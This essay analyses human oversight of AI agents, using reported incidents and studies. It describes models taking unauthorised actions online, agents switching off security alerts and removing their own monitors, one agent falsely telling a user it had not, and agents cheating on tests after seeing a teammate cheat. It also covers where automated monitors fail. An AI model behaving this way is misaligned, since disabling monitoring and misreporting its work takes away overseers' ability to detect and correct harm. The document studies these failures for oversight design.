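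The break-ins would not have happened if the connection had been closed, or if the model had stopped when it encountered signs of a real system. Since either change would have been enough, it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Another incident helps a little to separate the two causes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. The model still took unauthorised actions online, even though the connection was not misconfigured.

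Anthropic was also slow to find out. It reviewed its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and it didn't discover one January break-in until August. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six were involved in the three incidents it found. Many of the runs may never have reached the internet, so this figure may understate how often the models misbehaved when they had the chance.

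ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents' mistakes affected the monitoring itself. In one, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match the example it was copying, then told the user it hadn't.

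Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The table assigns each part of the two failures to the organisation or the model.

| Part of the failure | Anthropic's security tests | OpenAI's coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | Organisation: the test environment was online by mistake | Organisation: agents could alter their own monitoring |
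| The agent's decision | Model: discounted signs that the systems were real | Model: took routine instructions as permission |
| Flagging the problem | Organisation: searched its records only after another company's disclosure | Both: the agents weakened monitoring that the company had left within their reach |
| The agent's account | Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Model: one agent denied what it had done |

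The false denial is the clearest case here of a model causing a human check to fail. Even an alert person who relied on the agent's answer would have thought the monitor was still there. Comparing the old program with the new one should have exposed the change, so the company could still reduce the damage with a check that didn't depend on what the agent said.

OpenAI says it is making it harder for models to disable monitoring. This changes the oversight arrangement in response to a fault in the model, and OpenAI can do it without knowing why the agents disabled monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

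### Work that no one could review

People can't read everything that agents now produce, and neither better staff nor a better model would change that. After the January break-in came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. One person spending a minute on each would need about 4,600 working years to read them all. Anthropic used software to narrow them to 9.2 million, which would still take one person 88 working years, so it had Claude review those.

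Reading less detail doesn't fully solve the problem. Baum and colleagues argue that checks on overall patterns are too coarse for harm that becomes clear only afterwards. For example, an agent that handles a research group's email might give ten people one harmless detail each, and together these could reveal an unpublished result. Someone approving each email would see nothing wrong, and a weekly count of emails wouldn't show the leak either.

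More time wouldn't always help. Mitchell and colleagues note that simple questions, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. They also point out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, which limits what testing before launch can achieve.

This is a good argument against promising that a person checks everything, but a weaker one against oversight itself. Baum and colleagues draw on Sheridan's older account of supervising machines, which gives the supervisor five jobs: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Automation mainly displaces the monitoring. A person can still decide beforehand that the email agent may never mention unpublished work, and look for breaches afterwards. A company that gives an agent broad permissions is responsible for them, even if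 it says that nobody could have kept up with the agent.

### Whether people improve on the machine's decisions

Even with enough time, a person can make a decision worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

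Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the wide use of agents. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a later trial in which 92 doctors answered written cases about how to manage a patient's care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

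Such results don't transfer directly to an overseer with a stop button. In a joint decision, the person can replace the machine's correct answer with a wrong one. A clerk who can only hold payments can't release a bad one that the software has blocked, though she can stop additional payments, good or bad. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to the classifier raised the catch rate very slightly, but it took people's time and perhaps led to some needless refusals. The older research is therefore a better argument against letting clerks overrule the software's refusals than against letting them add their own.

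### Could human checks become unnecessary?

Some people expect better-aligned models, which more reliably do what people intend, to make human checks pointless. Gray Swan's results give this view some support, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Opus 5.5 was also the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments.

In the budget for the company with 40 agents, the agents attempted 500 harmful actions a year, each costing $10,000, and the company spent $988,000 on oversight when people reviewed one request in ten. The filter passed 90% of the harmful actions on to the reviewers. If they stop 60% of those, the spending pays for itself only while the agents attempt more than about 183 harmful actions a year. With a better model that attempted 100, it wouldn't pay for itself even if the reviewers caught every harmful action they saw. The company should then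 stop paying people to review routine requests.

That conclusion depends on the average loss. If one harmful action in a hundred cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the average would nearly double, and reviewers who stop 60% of harmful actions would again be worth their cost at 100 such actions a year. More capable models could make such losses more likely. According to the news site The Decoder, the AI Security Institute warns that these models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work, even if the models cheat no more often.

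A newer model isn't always better behaved. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off safeguards that would normally block such actions, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what customers would experience. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which measured different behaviour. A company therefore has to test each new version, even if the last one did well.

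Automated reviewers are a stronger reason to cut human checks, because they have already beaten people at catching clearly dangerous commands. But they don't necessarily stop agents from trying to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was almost always labelled as rejected. These attempts mostly waste effort when the reviewer can block bad code before anyone uses it, but they matter more when an agent's actions take effect before the review.

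Warnings between agents helped more than rejection. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Deployers can therefore reduce bad actions without adding people, but they still need someone to notice that the automatic test is accepting bad work.

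Automated reviewers also make mistakes that don't show up in their reports. The AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as minimum estimates, because the monitor can miss cases. Anthropic's first automated search overlooked a set of records, including the one from January. The company found the gap while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. When Claude reviews Claude's work, the reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the model it is checking, as happened with the two engineers who looked at the same chart.

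Better tools, such as backups and isolated test environments, can remove the need for many checks. But tools can't always distinguish a legitimate action from a harmful one. The agent that deleted another team's file was taking the kind of action its task called for, in a place it had access to. Recognising the mistake required someone who knew the file was still in use.

Isolation also protects people only if it is real. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, and everyone relied on that. Someone could have found the mistake by checking the connection before the tests began, without reading any record of what the models did.
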